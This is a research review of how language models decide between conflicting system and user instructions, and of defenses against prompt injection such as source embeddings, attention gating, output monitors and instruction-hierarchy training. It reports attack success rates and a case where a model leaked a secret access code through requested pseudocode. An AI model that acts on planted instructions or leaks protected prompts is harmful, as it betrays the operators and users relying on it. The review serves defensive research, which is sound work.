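
When the system prompt specifies English and the user asks for French, a model has to follow one instruction over the other. Researchers can predict which one it will follow quite accurately from its activations just before the reply begins, but much of that accuracy comes from knowing which two instructions conflict. They haven't shown at which layer the conflict is decided.

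### How often models follow the system prompt

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as at least 300 words and fewer than 50. They put one constraint in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message, then swapped them. Six models of the 2024 generation followed a single constraint 75–91% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the two constraints conflicted, the models followed the system prompt on average between 10% (Qwen 7B) and 46% (GPT-4o mini) of the time.

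All six models also tended to follow instructions for lowercase over capitals and for more sentences over fewer, whichever instruction had priority. Such a model seems to obey a system prompt that asks for lowercase and to disobey one that asks for capitals, though it may make no difference in either case whether the instruction comes from the system or the user.

Geng and colleagues conclude that social cues have more influence than the system role. They put two constraints in one user message and attributed one of them to a majority of experts. Among replies that satisfied exactly one constraint, Qwen 7B followed the experts' constraint 66% of the time, compared with 14% for a constraint in the system prompt. These figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers balanced the order of the socially framed constraints, so a cue with no effect would score about 50%, but they always put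 the system constraint first and the user's last, next to the task. Against that 50% baseline, consensus swayed all three models they tested (62–78%). But attributing a constraint to a CEO instead of an intern barely affected Qwen (54%) and seems to have backfired with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (32%).

Many newer models do much better. In the benchmark by McCauley and colleagues, GPT 5.4 complied with the system prompt in 98% of conflicts with a user and Gemma 4 31B in 96%, but Qwen 3 235B complied in only 60%. Average compliance on matched tests rose from 78% to 93% when the system prompt also included an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. A ban on using any tools was among the hardest rules to enforce, with 53% compliance.

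### What the system message adds

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 conflicts over language, format, tone and wording, and used programs to check which instruction each reply followed. Without a conflict, every model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time. In a conflict, the system compliance rate (the share of replies that follow the system's instruction and not the user's) ranged across models from 0.10 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 0.96.

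A low rate might mean that the system message carries no special weight, or only that the model prefers the later of two instructions. To separate these, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both instructions in a single user message. They then calculated the System Authority Delta,

$$\text{SAD} = \text{SCR}_{\text{bare}} - D_{\text{first}},$$

where $\text{SCR}_{\text{bare}}$ is the system compliance rate with plainly worded instructions and $D_{\text{first}}$ is how often the model follows the first instruction when both are in the user message. Suppose two models each follow the system prompt half the time. If one follows the first instruction 30% of the time in the control, its score is +0.20, so moving that instruction to the system message helped. If the other does so 80% of the time, its score is −0.30, and the move hurt.

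The score was +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B, +0.20 for gpt-oss-20b and +0.19 for the small Gemma-4-E4B. It was −0.15 for Qwen 2.5 7B, −0.26 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma-3-27B serves as a check because its chat template has no system role and merges the system text into the user's turn, which makes the two conditions nearly the same. Its score was close to zero (+0.02).

The control keeps the same words in the same order, but it changes more than the role, because it puts the two instructions in one message while the conflict condition puts them in separate messages. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) varied these features separately in 14 open models, most of them tested with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 26 configurations. When two conflicting lines shared a user message, the first won 72–95% of the time. When each had its own user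 message, the first won less often, by 20–61 percentage points. So splitting two instructions across messages weakens the first one even when neither is in the system prompt.

This might account for Llama's negative score. Laddha and colleagues didn't test Llama, but they compared the same labelled policy at the start of the real system message and at the start of a user message. In format tasks, which are closest to Balp-Straffon and colleagues' conflicts, putting the policy in the system message didn't lower its success in any of the 26 configurations and raised it by 11–14 points in the two gpt-oss models. The positive scores, including gpt-oss-20b's, may therefore understate what the system role contributes.

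In tasks where the model had to call a tool or write a file, putting the policy in the system message lowered its success in all 26 configurations, by 6–49 points. Chat templates also put the tool definitions in the system message, so changing the policy's role also changed its position relative to those definitions. Agent developers can't assume that a rule is safest in the system prompt, but it isn't yet clear that the role itself caused the drop.

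### An early signal in Llama 3.1 8B

Most of the work on what happens inside a model during these conflicts uses Llama 3.1 8B, which almost never follows the system instruction over the user's. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) expanded Geng and colleagues' set of prompts to 120,000 and trained linear probes at the last token before the reply. Each probe predicted whether the reply would follow the higher-ranked instruction, the lower-ranked one or neither. Performance rose steeply through the early layers and levelled off around layer 10 of 32, with AUROCs above 0.89. Zeng takes this as a sign that the model quickly forms a representation of its decision about which instruction to obey.

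The AUROC is less impressive than it looks, because Zeng pooled the scores for all three outcomes before calculating it. Suppose that 70% of replies follow the user, 20% follow neither and 10% follow the system. A probe that ignored the activations and assigned those three probabilities to every prompt would score 0.80, because the most common outcome, which is usually the correct one, would always get the highest probability. This baseline score rises as the outcomes become more uneven. That could also explain why Zeng found a stronger signal for system–user conflicts than for social ones, where the outcomes were probably more even.

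Zeng also compared the directions that the probes used. The directions for the three kinds of social conflict (authority, expertise and consensus) were similar, but the system–user direction was nearly perpendicular to all of them. This may mean that the model handles the two kinds of conflict differently, or it may reflect the format, since only the system–user prompts split the constraints between two messages.

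Another test asks which instruction pushes the model towards its first word. In the notation for attention heads, $c_{j \to i}$ is what a head adds to token $i$ on account of token $j$. Let $i$ be the last token before the reply, $y$ the token that the model then produces, and $w_y$ the vector that the network uses to score $y$. The system instruction's total contribution and its share are

$$C_{\text{sys}} = \sum_{j \in \text{sys}} \sum_{\text{heads}} w_y \cdot c_{j \to i}, \qquad S_{\text{sys}} = \frac{C_{\text{sys}}}{C_{\text{sys}} + C_{\text{user}}}.$$

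The system instruction's share was at least as large as the user's in only 6.5% of system–user conflicts. In consensus conflicts, the majority's instruction had an equal or larger share 71% of the time. The two instructions pushed in opposite directions in 26% of system–user conflicts and 16% of consensus conflicts, and Zeng interprets this opposition as the model detecting a conflict.

Zeng also reports how often the higher-ranked instruction pushed for the token while the other pushed against it, giving 10.9% for system–user conflicts and 71.7% for consensus. The paper describes these as percentages of all prompts, but the consensus figure can't be, because the two instructions pushed in opposite directions in only 16% of consensus prompts. Both figures are presumably percentages of the opposed cases, which would mean that the system instruction pushed for the token and the user instruction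 pushed against it in only about 3% of all system–user prompts.

This method counts only the information that the last token draws directly from the instructions. If the system instruction "at least 10 sentences" reaches the last token indirectly, through tokens in the user's question that absorbed it in lower layers, the method misses its effect. The first token of the reply may also have little to do with the conflict, since a reply of four sentences and a reply of twelve can both open with "The".

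Finally, Zeng tried to use the model's stronger obedience to social cues to make it follow system instructions. The steering vector was the average layer-12 activation in consensus conflicts minus the average in system–user conflicts. The test question asked for the capital of China, and one role's instruction required fewer than 5 words while the other's required more than 30. Stronger steering shortened the answer whichever role had asked for brevity. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following without favouring either role. A simpler explanation is that it shortens replies, and a random vector of the same magnitude also shortened them in one of the two role assignments.

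### What the prompt alone predicts

Balp-Straffon and colleagues added the comparison that Zeng's probes lacked. They too predicted the outcome from the last token before Llama's reply, but considered only replies that clearly followed one side, with equal numbers of each. They found directions in three ways. The simplest is the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes, $\mu_{\text{sys}} - \mu_{\text{user}}$. A second method, the mass-mean probe, adjusts this for the ordinary spread of the activations, given by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

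$$v_{\text{mass}} = \Sigma^{-1}\left(\mu_{\text{sys}} - \mu_{\text{user}}\right).$$

The third is logistic regression, the usual linear probe. The baseline was a classifier trained without the activations, using only the identity of the conflict, the style of wording in each role, and which of the two constraints was in the system prompt. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes, was 0.80.

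| Method | Best layer (of 32) | Balanced accuracy | Gain over the prompt's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 14 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression | 20 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Mass-mean | 26 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

This baseline badly weakens the case for an early decision. Suppose a model follows the system prompt in 90% of conflicts over lists and 10% of conflicts over tense. A probe that detected only whether the prompt was about lists or tense would predict the outcome with 90% accuracy, and it could do so in the first few layers. An accuracy curve that levels off at layer 10 may therefore show only that the network has identified the instructions by then. In the table, the method that peaks earliest barely improves on the prompt-feature baseline.

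The 17-point gain at layer 26 is better evidence, but the baseline was probably too weak because it gave each feature a fixed weight and had no terms for combinations of features. If a model always writes prose when one instruction asks for prose and the other for JSON, it follows the system prompt only when that prompt asks for prose. The conflict and the arrangement together then predict the outcome perfectly, but the baseline couldn't learn this because it had a single weight for the arrangement across all 41 conflicts. Geng and colleagues found strong preferences of this kind, so a baseline with terms for combinations would probably score well above 0.80.

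Another result supports the same conclusion. In Qwen 2.5 7B and gpt-oss-20b, probes trained and tested at the same position stayed accurate, apparently even at the last token of the system prompt. That token comes before the user's message, so a probe there can only be using information that helps predict the outcome, such as which constraint the system prompt contains.

The probes also don't seem to have found a general signal that the system instruction will win. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a probe on one category of conflict and tested it on another, balanced accuracy averaged 0.50 in Qwen and 0.56 in gpt-oss. Even within a category it averaged only 0.68 and 0.65, far below the 0.95 and 0.93 for all conflicts pooled. Smaller training sets may explain some of this drop, but differences between categories probably account for much of the pooled accuracy. The pooled scores also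 came from tokens in the reply, in Qwen's case the last one, and by then a probe can detect whether the model has written JSON.

### Prediction and decision

Even a probe that beat every baseline might be reading a prediction of the decision rather than the decision itself. A doctor may correctly predict from a patient's age and habits that the patient will turn down an operation, before the patient has decided anything. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports that probes applied early in a model's written reasoning could predict, well above chance, whether its final answer would be correct. Those early activations can't contain a check of steps the model hasn't written yet. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that decodable information about the future may reflect anticipation rather than planning.

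To find where a model decides between conflicting instructions, researchers would first have to remove cues in the prompt that reveal the outcome. They could train probes on prompts that keep the same two instructions in the same roles and wording and vary only the task, so that the model sometimes follows the system and sometimes the user. If accuracy stayed near chance up to layer 15 and then rose, this would be much better evidence of when the outcome is settled. They could then swap activations between runs with opposite outcomes to find the layer from which the swap changes which instruction the model follows. If the application picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, activations before the reply can encode at most the odds of each outcome.

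Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, looked for the attention heads involved in the decision. They compared each head's attention pattern on prompts where system and user instructions agree with its pattern on matched prompts where they conflict. The heads whose patterns changed most were concentrated in layers 18–22 of Llama 3.1 8B and 19–23 of Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers. But the conflicting prompts also contain different words, such as an order to ignore the system instructions, and the patterns of heads that respond to those words would change whether or not those heads help settle the conflict.

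To check the location, Wan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama only in the layers they had found. In one set-up, accuracy on medical questions reached 34.8%, compared with about 33% when they trained all layers or the upper half, and 31.3% when they trained randomly chosen layers. These differences are small, and accuracy on medical questions is weak evidence of which instruction the model follows when system and user instructions conflict.

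### Steering towards the system prompt

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested whether changing the activations changes which instruction the model follows. They used four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". Each constraint was used once as the system instruction and once as the user instruction, giving eight cases. They trained a logistic regression probe for each conflict at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged the four probe directions and added the average to the activations as the model wrote. Counting only coherent replies, compliance with the system instruction rose from 0.132 to 0.530.

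The mass-mean direction separated the outcomes best at that layer, yet steering with it reached only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The two outcomes differ by 2 on the first, which has a variance of 4, and by 0.2 on the second, which has a variance of 0.01. Then

$$\mu_{\text{sys}} - \mu_{\text{user}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_{\text{mass}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2/4 \\ 0.2/0.01 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 20 \end{pmatrix}.$$

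The second coordinate is the more reliable clue, so the probe relies on it almost entirely. But steering along $v_{\text{mass}}$ barely moves the first coordinate, where most of the difference lies, and pushes the second far outside its normal range. The cosine between the two vectors is only 0.12. In Llama, the average cosine between the difference in means and the mass-mean direction was 0.02, and the averages for the other pairs of methods were 0.07 and 0.30. The same data can thus yield nearly unrelated directions, so finding them isn't evidence of separate mechanisms. This is another reason to be cautious about Zeng's perpendicular directions.

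Steering a model along the direction an accurate probe finds often works poorly. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests seven ways of choosing a direction related to correct answers, and all of them changed the output, but not in the intended way. On medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.002) between a probe's confidence and the effect of steering.

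The rise to 0.530 is evidence that layer 12 can influence the outcome, but the eight cases show that the vector didn't simply favour the system. When the system instruction was to use plain text and the user's was to use JSON, the steered model followed the system 85% of the time. When the system instruction was to use JSON, compliance stayed very low. The vector therefore seems to have promoted plain text regardless of which instruction required it. The results for the tense conflict were just as one-sided. Compliance exceeded 0.65 in both arrangements only for lists and greetings, and a push towards the system's instruction should produce high compliance in both.

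The checker also counted some steered replies as successes when they hadn't followed the instruction. One was supposed to use the present tense but avoided the past by using the future. The rates for the individual cases average at least 0.59, higher than the overall 0.530, so the filter for incoherent text probably removed more replies from the cases that responded to steering. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also didn't steer with the plain difference in means or with a random vector, comparisons that would have shown how much of the effect depends on the direction.

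An intervention that succeeds at layer 12 doesn't show that the decision happens there either, because the twenty layers above it still process the altered activations and the decision could happen in any of them.

### Which stage fails in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so part of the decision about which instruction to follow may appear in that text. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) divide the process into three stages: identifying the relevant instructions, resolving the conflict by rank, and carrying out the result in the reply. They assign each failure to the first stage that went wrong, and they use a language model to help judge the first two stages from the written reasoning.

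They tested Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 541 conflicts over rules such as word counts and 1,860 over safety, such as attempts to extract a secret. Between the system prompt and the conflicting request they inserted no ordinary exchanges, four or eight. Longer conversations generally meant more failures, but the stage at which models failed varied:

- On rule following, Qwen mostly resolved the conflict wrongly when the two instructions were close together. As the conversation grew, it increasingly failed to identify the instructions. Gemma shifted the same way, with fewer failures overall.
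- On safety, Qwen mainly failed to resolve the conflict by rank, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly failed to carry out a correct resolution.

In one safety example, the system prompt defined a secret access code and forbade the model to reveal it. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system prompt. In its reasoning, the model noted that the reply must not contain the access code, but it then included the code in the pseudocode. A probe for the model's decision could therefore have been perfectly accurate about the reasoning and still wrong about the reply.

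The shift towards identification failures should be read with some caution. Kariyappa and Suh define overlooking a conflict between two correctly identified instructions as a resolution failure, but their scoring procedure counts it as an identification failure, which inflates that total. The model's written reasoning is also an imperfect record, as they acknowledge, and a model might take account of an instruction without mentioning it.

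A separate experiment suggests that a long conversation doesn't erase the system prompt's instruction, but that the model stops following it unless something prompts it to check. The system prompt told Gemma to respond only in English, and the user eventually asked for the previous reply in French. Compliance fell from 61.7% after one inserted exchange to zero after eight. Yet at every length, Gemma answered almost perfectly when asked explicitly whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, or whether its reply had violated one.

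Kariyappa and Suh built two repairs on this. An input monitor runs the same model in parallel and checks only whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. If it does, the system discards the reply in progress and starts again with a warning. An output monitor reviews the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if it breaks a rule. The output monitor cut rule-following failures by 81–99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. It can catch mistakes in carrying out a decision, which the input monitor can't, but it raised the median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the input monitor. It also warned unnecessarily on 21% of harmless safety prompts with Claude, though never with the other two models.

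Both repairs were less effective against an attacker that revised its prompt after each failure. For GPT-5.3, the input monitor reduced successful attacks by 45% and the output monitor by 30%. The input monitor had flagged almost all the attacks that still succeeded. In those cases, the model had detected the conflict and received a warning but still followed the wrong instruction.

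## Marking the source of text through training and architecture

Monitors leave the model's own handling of roles as it was. Other researchers retrain the model, or alter its architecture so that software can tell the network directly where each token came from. Findings about what happens inside models seem to favour altering the architecture, and the argument for letting them guide design rests on four premises:

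- Models lose track of where text came from.
- Experiments can locate the layers where this happens.
- A network would use a stronger source signal if it received one there.
- The gain would survive new attacks, including attackers who adapt to the defence.

The role probes support only a weaker version of the claim that models lose track of the source of text. Tags leave a trace in the activations, but style and position usually outweigh it. Failures in the benchmark by McCauley and colleagues fit this version. Several models resisted planted instructions to take unauthorised actions more reliably than planted instructions to change the language or facts of a reply. Both kinds arrived in tool output, so the models should have resisted them equally if resistance depended on source alone. It probably also depended on how suspicious each instruction looked.

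### Marking tokens at the input

The most direct remedy is to give the same word a different starting vector in each role. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a learned source vector to every token:

$$e_m = E^{\text{Tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{Seg}}[h_m].$$

Here $x_m$ is the token and $h_m$ is its source, which can be system, user, data or the model's own output. The method adds four vectors of 4,096 numbers each to Llama 3 8B, and the researchers then fine-tune the whole model to use them. Software assigns $h_m$, so nobody can forge it by typing a fake tag. Wu and colleagues reasoned that ordinary tags mark only a few tokens and that their signal would probably fade in a long context. They inferred this from the architecture and had not measured it inside a model.

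Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on harmless examples and tested it on four standard types of prompt injection. With segment embeddings, the model resisted 66% of the attacks, compared with 51% with special delimiter tokens alone. When the training data included attacks, both versions resisted over 99% of the familiar types. On variants absent from training, the version with segment embeddings resisted 90% and the version with only delimiters resisted 83%. The quality of ordinary replies hardly changed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers limited robustness against adaptive attackers. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to five ranks of instruction, with a new pair of delimiters for each.

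Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the starting vectors of data tokens instead. They split each vector into pairs of numbers and turn every pair by the same angle:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1' \\ x_2' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A 90° rotation turns $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, \dots)$ into $(-x_2, x_1, -x_4, x_3, \dots)$, which is perpendicular to the original. The rotation adds no trainable parameters, but the model still needs fine-tuning to work with it.

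To measure separation, the researchers place an extra instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. The separation score is the share of extra instructions that a model ignores in the data part, counting only those it carries out in the instruction part. In Qwen3 8B the score peaked at 71.4% with a 90° rotation. A 180° rotation scored lower even though it puts the two versions of a token further apart, at $x$ and $-x$, so distance alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit.

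The way the first layer reads these vectors may explain more. Leaving normalisation aside, a weight matrix $W$ turns a token's vector into

$$\underbrace{Wx}_{\text{instruction}}, \qquad \underbrace{Wx + Ws}_{\text{data, source vector } s}, \qquad \underbrace{(WR)\,x}_{\text{data, rotation } R}.$$

Adding a source vector shifts every data token by the same amount, which later layers could easily cancel. Rotating the data embeddings in effect gives data its own matrix $WR$, so the same word produces different queries, keys and values in data than it does in instructions.

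Rotation raised separation scores by 12 to 44 percentage points over delimiters in six models, even though the training data contained no attacks. On one collection of fixed injections in text, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a harder collection, it fell from 45% to 36%, but nearly all of that drop came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. The average for the other four models went from about 50% to 49%. Mistral also followed fewer legitimate instructions, carrying out 25% of the extra ones in the instruction part, down from 45%.

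Segment embeddings were no better than delimiters on average in the same experiments, and in Qwen3 8B they lowered the separation score from 45% to 35%. Some of the difference from Wu and colleagues' results may come from the baselines, since the delimiter models in these experiments also had a prompt identifying which parts were data.

### Whether the network uses the signal

The best evidence that a network uses a source signal comes from an experiment by Zverev and colleagues on a model trained with rotation. They kept the text of an injected instruction the same but gave its tokens the unrotated vectors used for instruction text, and the model followed the injection almost twice as often. Ye and colleagues had no such experiment.

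Zverev and colleagues also trained probes at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. In half the prompts the data was itself an instruction, so wording alone wasn't enough to tell them apart. Probes on the models with segment embeddings or rotation started at 100% accuracy, as expected with the signal in the input. In later layers, accuracy with segment embeddings fell to about the level of the delimiter model, while accuracy with rotation stayed higher.

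This suggests that a source vector at the input can fade with depth. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary models lose the source at some particular layer. In the delimiter model, the probes could separate the tokens reliably only after several layers, so the distinction built up where it should have disappeared if that idea were right. The instruction also seems to have come before the data in every prompt, so the probes' accuracy may partly reflect position.

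A second analysis is weaker than it looks. The researchers trained a classifier to find a direction for "this is an instruction". It classified 39% of injected tokens as instructions in the delimiter model and 15% in the rotated model. But the non-instruction examples used to train the rotated model's classifier were rotated too, so the classifier could have learned to detect the rotation itself. It would then classify fewer injected tokens as instructions even if the network still treated the injected text as an instruction.

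### Supplying the signal at every layer

If an input signal fades, a designer could keep renewing it. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, give each layer $\ell$ its own table of source vectors $S_\ell$ and add the right one to every token as it enters the layer:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell)} + S_\ell[k_i],$$

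where $k_i$ is the token's rank. They add another vector after the last layer. With three ranks, Llama 3.1 8B needs $33 \times 3 \times 4{,}096$, or about 0.4 million, extra numbers. That is 0.005% of the model, and the additional computing at run time is negligible. Their inspiration was position information, which worked better once designers supplied it throughout the network. That the source signal weakens on its way up was a hypothesis.

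Delimiters, segment embeddings and signals at every layer all held fixed attacks to a success rate of 1% or less, so those tests couldn't rank them. An attack optimised against each model could:

| Model | Training against attacks | Delimiters | Source vector at input | Source vector at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Supervised | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Supervised | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
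| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Preference | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Preference | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Preference | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

The signal at every layer did best in all six rows. Kariyappa and Suh report an improvement of 1.6 to 9.2 times over the next best method, though the last row works out to 1.4. The loss in usefulness was mostly small. The main exception was Llama 3.1 8B after supervised training, where the win rate dropped by 4.2%.

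The choice of training method mattered about as much. In the two larger models, switching from supervised to preference training helped the input-only version more than adding the signal at every layer did. In Qwen, attack success fell from 36.6% to 7.7% with preference training, but only to 22.6% with the extra signals. The table probably understates the effect of preference training, because the attacker had four times as many optimisation steps against the models trained that way. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, almost all of the gain came from the extra signals.

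### Does depth explain the gain?

These results don't isolate depth, because adding a source vector at every layer also adds more of it. The residual stream is a running sum, so a vector added at the input is still part of the total at layer 20. Writing $u_i^{(j)}$ for what layer $j$ itself adds, the stream entering layer $\ell$ is

$$e_i + s + \sum_{j<\ell} u_i^{(j)} \quad\text{in one design, and}\quad e_i + \sum_{j\le\ell} S_j[k_i] + \sum_{j<\ell} u_i^{(j)} \quad\text{in the other.}$$

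Suppose $s$ starts at a tenth of the activation's length and the activation grows twentyfold through the layers. Unless some layer amplifies $s$, it ends at a two-hundredth of the activation's length. A larger $s$ at the input might then work as well as adding new vectors at higher layers. Size clearly matters, since Kariyappa and Suh had to make the initial vectors five times larger for the method to work well in Qwen, which has larger activations. They made the same change to segment embeddings, but the version with a signal at every layer still had many more vectors to train, and each layer could get the signal in a form suited to it.

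The vector after the last layer can't help the model tell sources apart. The model predicts each word of the reply from a token that always has the same rank, so this vector changes the next-word scores in the same way whatever the context contains.

To test whether depth matters, a study could add the signal at only one layer, scaled to a fixed fraction of the activation vector's length there, and repeat the training for each layer. If adding it at layer 12 worked better than adding it at the input or at layer 25, and role probes had independently identified layer 12, there would be a strong case for using findings about a model's mechanisms to guide its design. None of the comparisons between delimiters, segment embeddings, rotation and signals at every layer includes this test.

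### Gating attention by source

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, add no source vector and instead control how much each attention head reads from each source. Software labels tokens as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. Every head has a learned gate $g$, between 0 and 1, for each pairing of a reading token's label $c_i$ with a source token's label $c_j$:

$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = \frac{g_{c_i c_j} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} g_{c_i c_m} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}.$$

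If a head splits its attention equally between a user's request and a planted command, a gate of 0.1 on the command raises the request's share from 50% to 91%. Training sets only the gates, 46,080 numbers in Llama 3.3 70B, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

This design draws more on interpretability research than the others do. It builds on findings that attention heads specialise and that prompt injections shift the attention of certain heads away from the original instruction. Shilov and colleagues trained the gates on the same examples as SecAlign, which uses preference training and ordinary tags, then compared the two methods under an adaptive attacker.

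| Model | Undefended | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

These are the highest success rates any of their attackers reached. On the fixed version of the same benchmark, attacks had a 0% success rate against all three variants of gpt-oss-20b, so good results on fixed attacks are very poor evidence that a defence will hold. The gated gpt-oss-20b also did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, where the best attacker succeeded 36% of the time.

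The 10% and 1% figures are probably lower than what a determined attacker could achieve. An attacker trained against the gated gpt-oss-20b succeeded only 3% of the time, less often than one trained against SecAlign and then transferred to the gated model. Shilov and colleagues think the attacker trained on the gated model had too few early successes to learn from. A different attack, with access to the model's internals, reached a 50% success rate against every version, though the gates roughly tripled the computing it needed.

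The gates barely reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. On a hard multiple-choice test with five worked examples in the prompt, gpt-oss-20b scored 68% with no defense, 67% with gates, 59% with SecAlign and 52% with rotation. With SecAlign, the model often answered one of the worked examples instead of the final question, which looks like another of the position shortcuts that Wang and colleagues described. The model with gates didn't show this problem, despite being trained on the same data. That may be because training could change so little, rather than because the source signal was better.

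Rotation did much worse here than in Zverev and colleagues' own tests, and gpt-oss-20b almost stopped making usable tool calls. The problem may be that rotation was added to a finished reasoning model, whereas the original method started from models without instruction tuning and covered single exchanges. The gates also hurt performance. They cut Llama's success on one set of agent tasks from 34% to 18%, and with them gpt-oss-20b alerted the user to injected instructions only 3% of the time, down from 11%.

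Shilov and colleagues also checked their method with role probes. In gpt-oss-20b with gates, the probes identified tool output more accurately across layers and gave injected text a lower user score. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' account, but Shilov and colleagues trained new probes on the gated model with the gates active. Software was supplying each token's source to every layer, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The result doesn't show that the better role scores caused the robustness.

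The gain also did not come from one group of heads. Most gates reduced attention to untrusted text, but a minority increased it. With either group switched off, gpt-oss-20b obeyed injected requests to send an email about 0.3% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the undefended model. Rates this low are a weak test, but they give no sign that the repair has to be made in one particular place.

There may also be a limit to what any such signal can achieve. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that attacks can't be prevented perfectly in architectures that represent instructions and data in the same way without enforcing a separation. Part of the proof is that such a network can't reliably recover where text came from, but labels from outside software would get around that. The other parts seem harder to avoid. Attention still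 brings untrusted text into the computation that controls behaviour, and finite training can't cover every phrasing of an attack. The proof doesn't establish how rare successful attacks could become, which is what matters for most applications.

### Training without a new architecture

The large laboratories have mostly tried to train the ranking into their models. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024 and trained a model on conflicts between its levels. GPT-4o mini was an early product to use it. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that an existing attack still scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 is complete success. The training was therefore far from sufficient, but these scores don't show how much it helped.

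By 2025, researchers were using reasoning models. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, had such models work out how the system and user instructions relate before replying. They took 7,192 prompts whose constraints a program can check, and rewrote half so that the user contradicted the system prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewarded replies that satisfied the system's constraint. Accuracy in conflicts, on a separate benchmark, rose as follows:

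| Model | No written reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and a reminder of the ranking | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 25% | 35% | 46% | 63% |
| Qwen3 14B | 29% | 41% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 43% | 71% | 91% | 93% |

The last row is some evidence against the idea that models lose track of the source of text. With the same weights and tags, Qwen3.6 went from 43% to 91% when it reasoned and was reminded that the system prompt takes precedence. The information needed to rank the instructions must already have been available to the model, even if it came from position rather than the tags, but the model did not routinely use it. Random rewards brought no improvement in conflicts, so Qwen3 8B's gains from training depended on rewarding the right behaviour.

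OpenAI's work from March 2026 also uses reinforcement learning. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a procedure on sets of acceptable replies. Going down from the system message, let $F_i$ be the replies that role $i$ would accept and $A_{i-1}$ those still allowed by the roles above it. Then

$$A_i = A_{i-1} \cap F_i \quad \text{when some reply lies in both sets, and} \quad A_i = A_{i-1} \quad \text{when none does.}$$

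Taken literally, this discards all of a role's instructions as soon as one of them conflicts. If the system prompt requires English and the user asks for French in JSON, the request for JSON is discarded too. Guo and colleagues say that the model should discard only the conflicting instructions, but a model can't learn that distinction from the reward. In conflict tasks, the program checks only the higher-ranked instruction, so a model could score well while ignoring the user's other requests.

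To discourage needless refusals, the training includes tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and refusing counts as failure. Training on the full set of tasks raised GPT-5 Mini's average robustness over 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, while its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%. Leaving out the tasks that penalize refusal raised average robustness further, to 95.7%, but lowered the helpfulness score on safety conversations from 0.77 to 0.61.

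Human testers who could revise their attempts succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% after training. Adding an output monitor lowered the rate to 7.1%. An automated attacker that trained against the finished model kept improving, so success rates could be higher than these.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives behavioural reasons for the design, in which interpretability played no visible part. One reason is the risk that a model fails because an instruction is too complicated, not because it misjudged the ranking of instructions. Guo and colleagues then evaluated the result by the model's replies, without probing its activations.

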